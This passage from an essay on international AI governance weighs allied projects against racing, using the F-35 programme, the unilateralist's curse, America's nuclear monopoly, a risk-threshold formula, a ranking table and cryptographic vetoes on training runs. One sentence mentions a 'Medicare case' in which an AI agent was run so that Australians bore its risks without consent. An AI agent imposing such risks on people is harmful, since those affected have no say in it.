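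Belfield's model for an alliance is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries shared the cost and received access according to their contribution. Such guarantees can be conditional. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish factories made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. A country buying access to AI could ask for stronger protection, such as a copy of the AI model in a secure data centre on its own territory. The developer's home government couldn't easily switch that copy off, although it could refuse to replace it when a better model came out.

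### Extra checks or extra racers

Efforts like these could make AI safer by giving more governments a say, or more dangerous by adding competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, extra teams add danger by narrowing the gap between the top two, so a project far behind the leaders has little effect. If China is seven months behind the United States and Europe is 18 months behind, an American developer that wants to be careful still has to worry about China. A European project would add to the pressure only if it came close to the Chinese projects or overtook them.

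A modest national programme may do more good than a very ambitious one. It trains people who can understand what a foreign developer tells them, and the AI Office is short of such people. It may also help a government get access to models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency the use of its restricted Mythos model. Such an offer is much more useful to an agency whose staff can test the model properly.

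There is another danger in adding developers at the frontier. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider several people who could each take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them mean well, the one who most overestimates the benefits will act. If each of *n* developers has a probability *q* of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

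$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one developer and 41% with five. The increase would be smaller if developers tended to make the same mistakes. A sixth frontier developer in Paris would add to the risk, whereas an authority that can only block releases, as the EU can in its own market, reduces it.

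### Whether a lone leader would be careful

If adding developers is dangerous, it might be better for one country to be far ahead. A leader with no close rival can delay a release for six months of tests without losing its position. Belfield makes a version of this argument for an American project that includes allies. Such a project would have more money and more secure supplies than a purely national one, and so a clearer lead. The leader could also offer to share its technology, which everyone would want, in exchange for safeguards.

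The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its behaviour gives both sides some evidence. In June 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority and eventually giving up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working. The United States didn't use the weapon again. It had time to be careful, but it used some of that time to extend its lead, increasing its stockpile from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

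A lone leader may also accept more risk than the rest of the world would. Suppose that a powerful AI would bring the world a benefit *B* if it worked and do harm *H* if it failed, which has probability *p*. If the host country gets a share *β* of the benefit and suffers a share *η* of the harm, it gains by going ahead as long as *p* is below

$$p^* = \frac{\beta B}{\beta B+\eta H}$$

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the world should accept a risk of up to 10%. A host country that gets half the benefit but suffers a quarter of the harm would accept up to 18%. Everyone else would bear three quarters of the harm from a decision they had no part in. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent for its own purposes, and Australians bore the risk without agreeing to it.

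The two arguments are compatible, because a large lead gives the leader time, which removes one reason to be reckless, but doesn't give it any reason to care about foreigners. A close race could still be worse for those foreigners than a selfish leader, since competitors may take risks that even their own citizens would reject. Countries without frontier developers seem better off seeking a share in the leader's decisions than building a rival, if the leader will give them one.

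Belfield compares three kinds of project on this basis, ranking them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| | Private companies | One national government | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids race dynamics | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria but last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the one for peacefulness is especially debatable, since China might see an alliance of its rivals as more threatening than the United States alone. The project would also leave out most of the world's people, including those of India, Brazil and Nigeria.

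According to Uuk, Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. These would include more countries, but so far neither gives them any power over a developer. Belfield describes a technical way to give partner countries that power. The chips for a frontier training run would start only after every partner had approved the run with its own cryptographic key. Each partner would then have a veto that the host couldn't forget the way American officials forgot their wartime promises to Britain. But the host would have to agree to this while it was still ahead and had the least need to.
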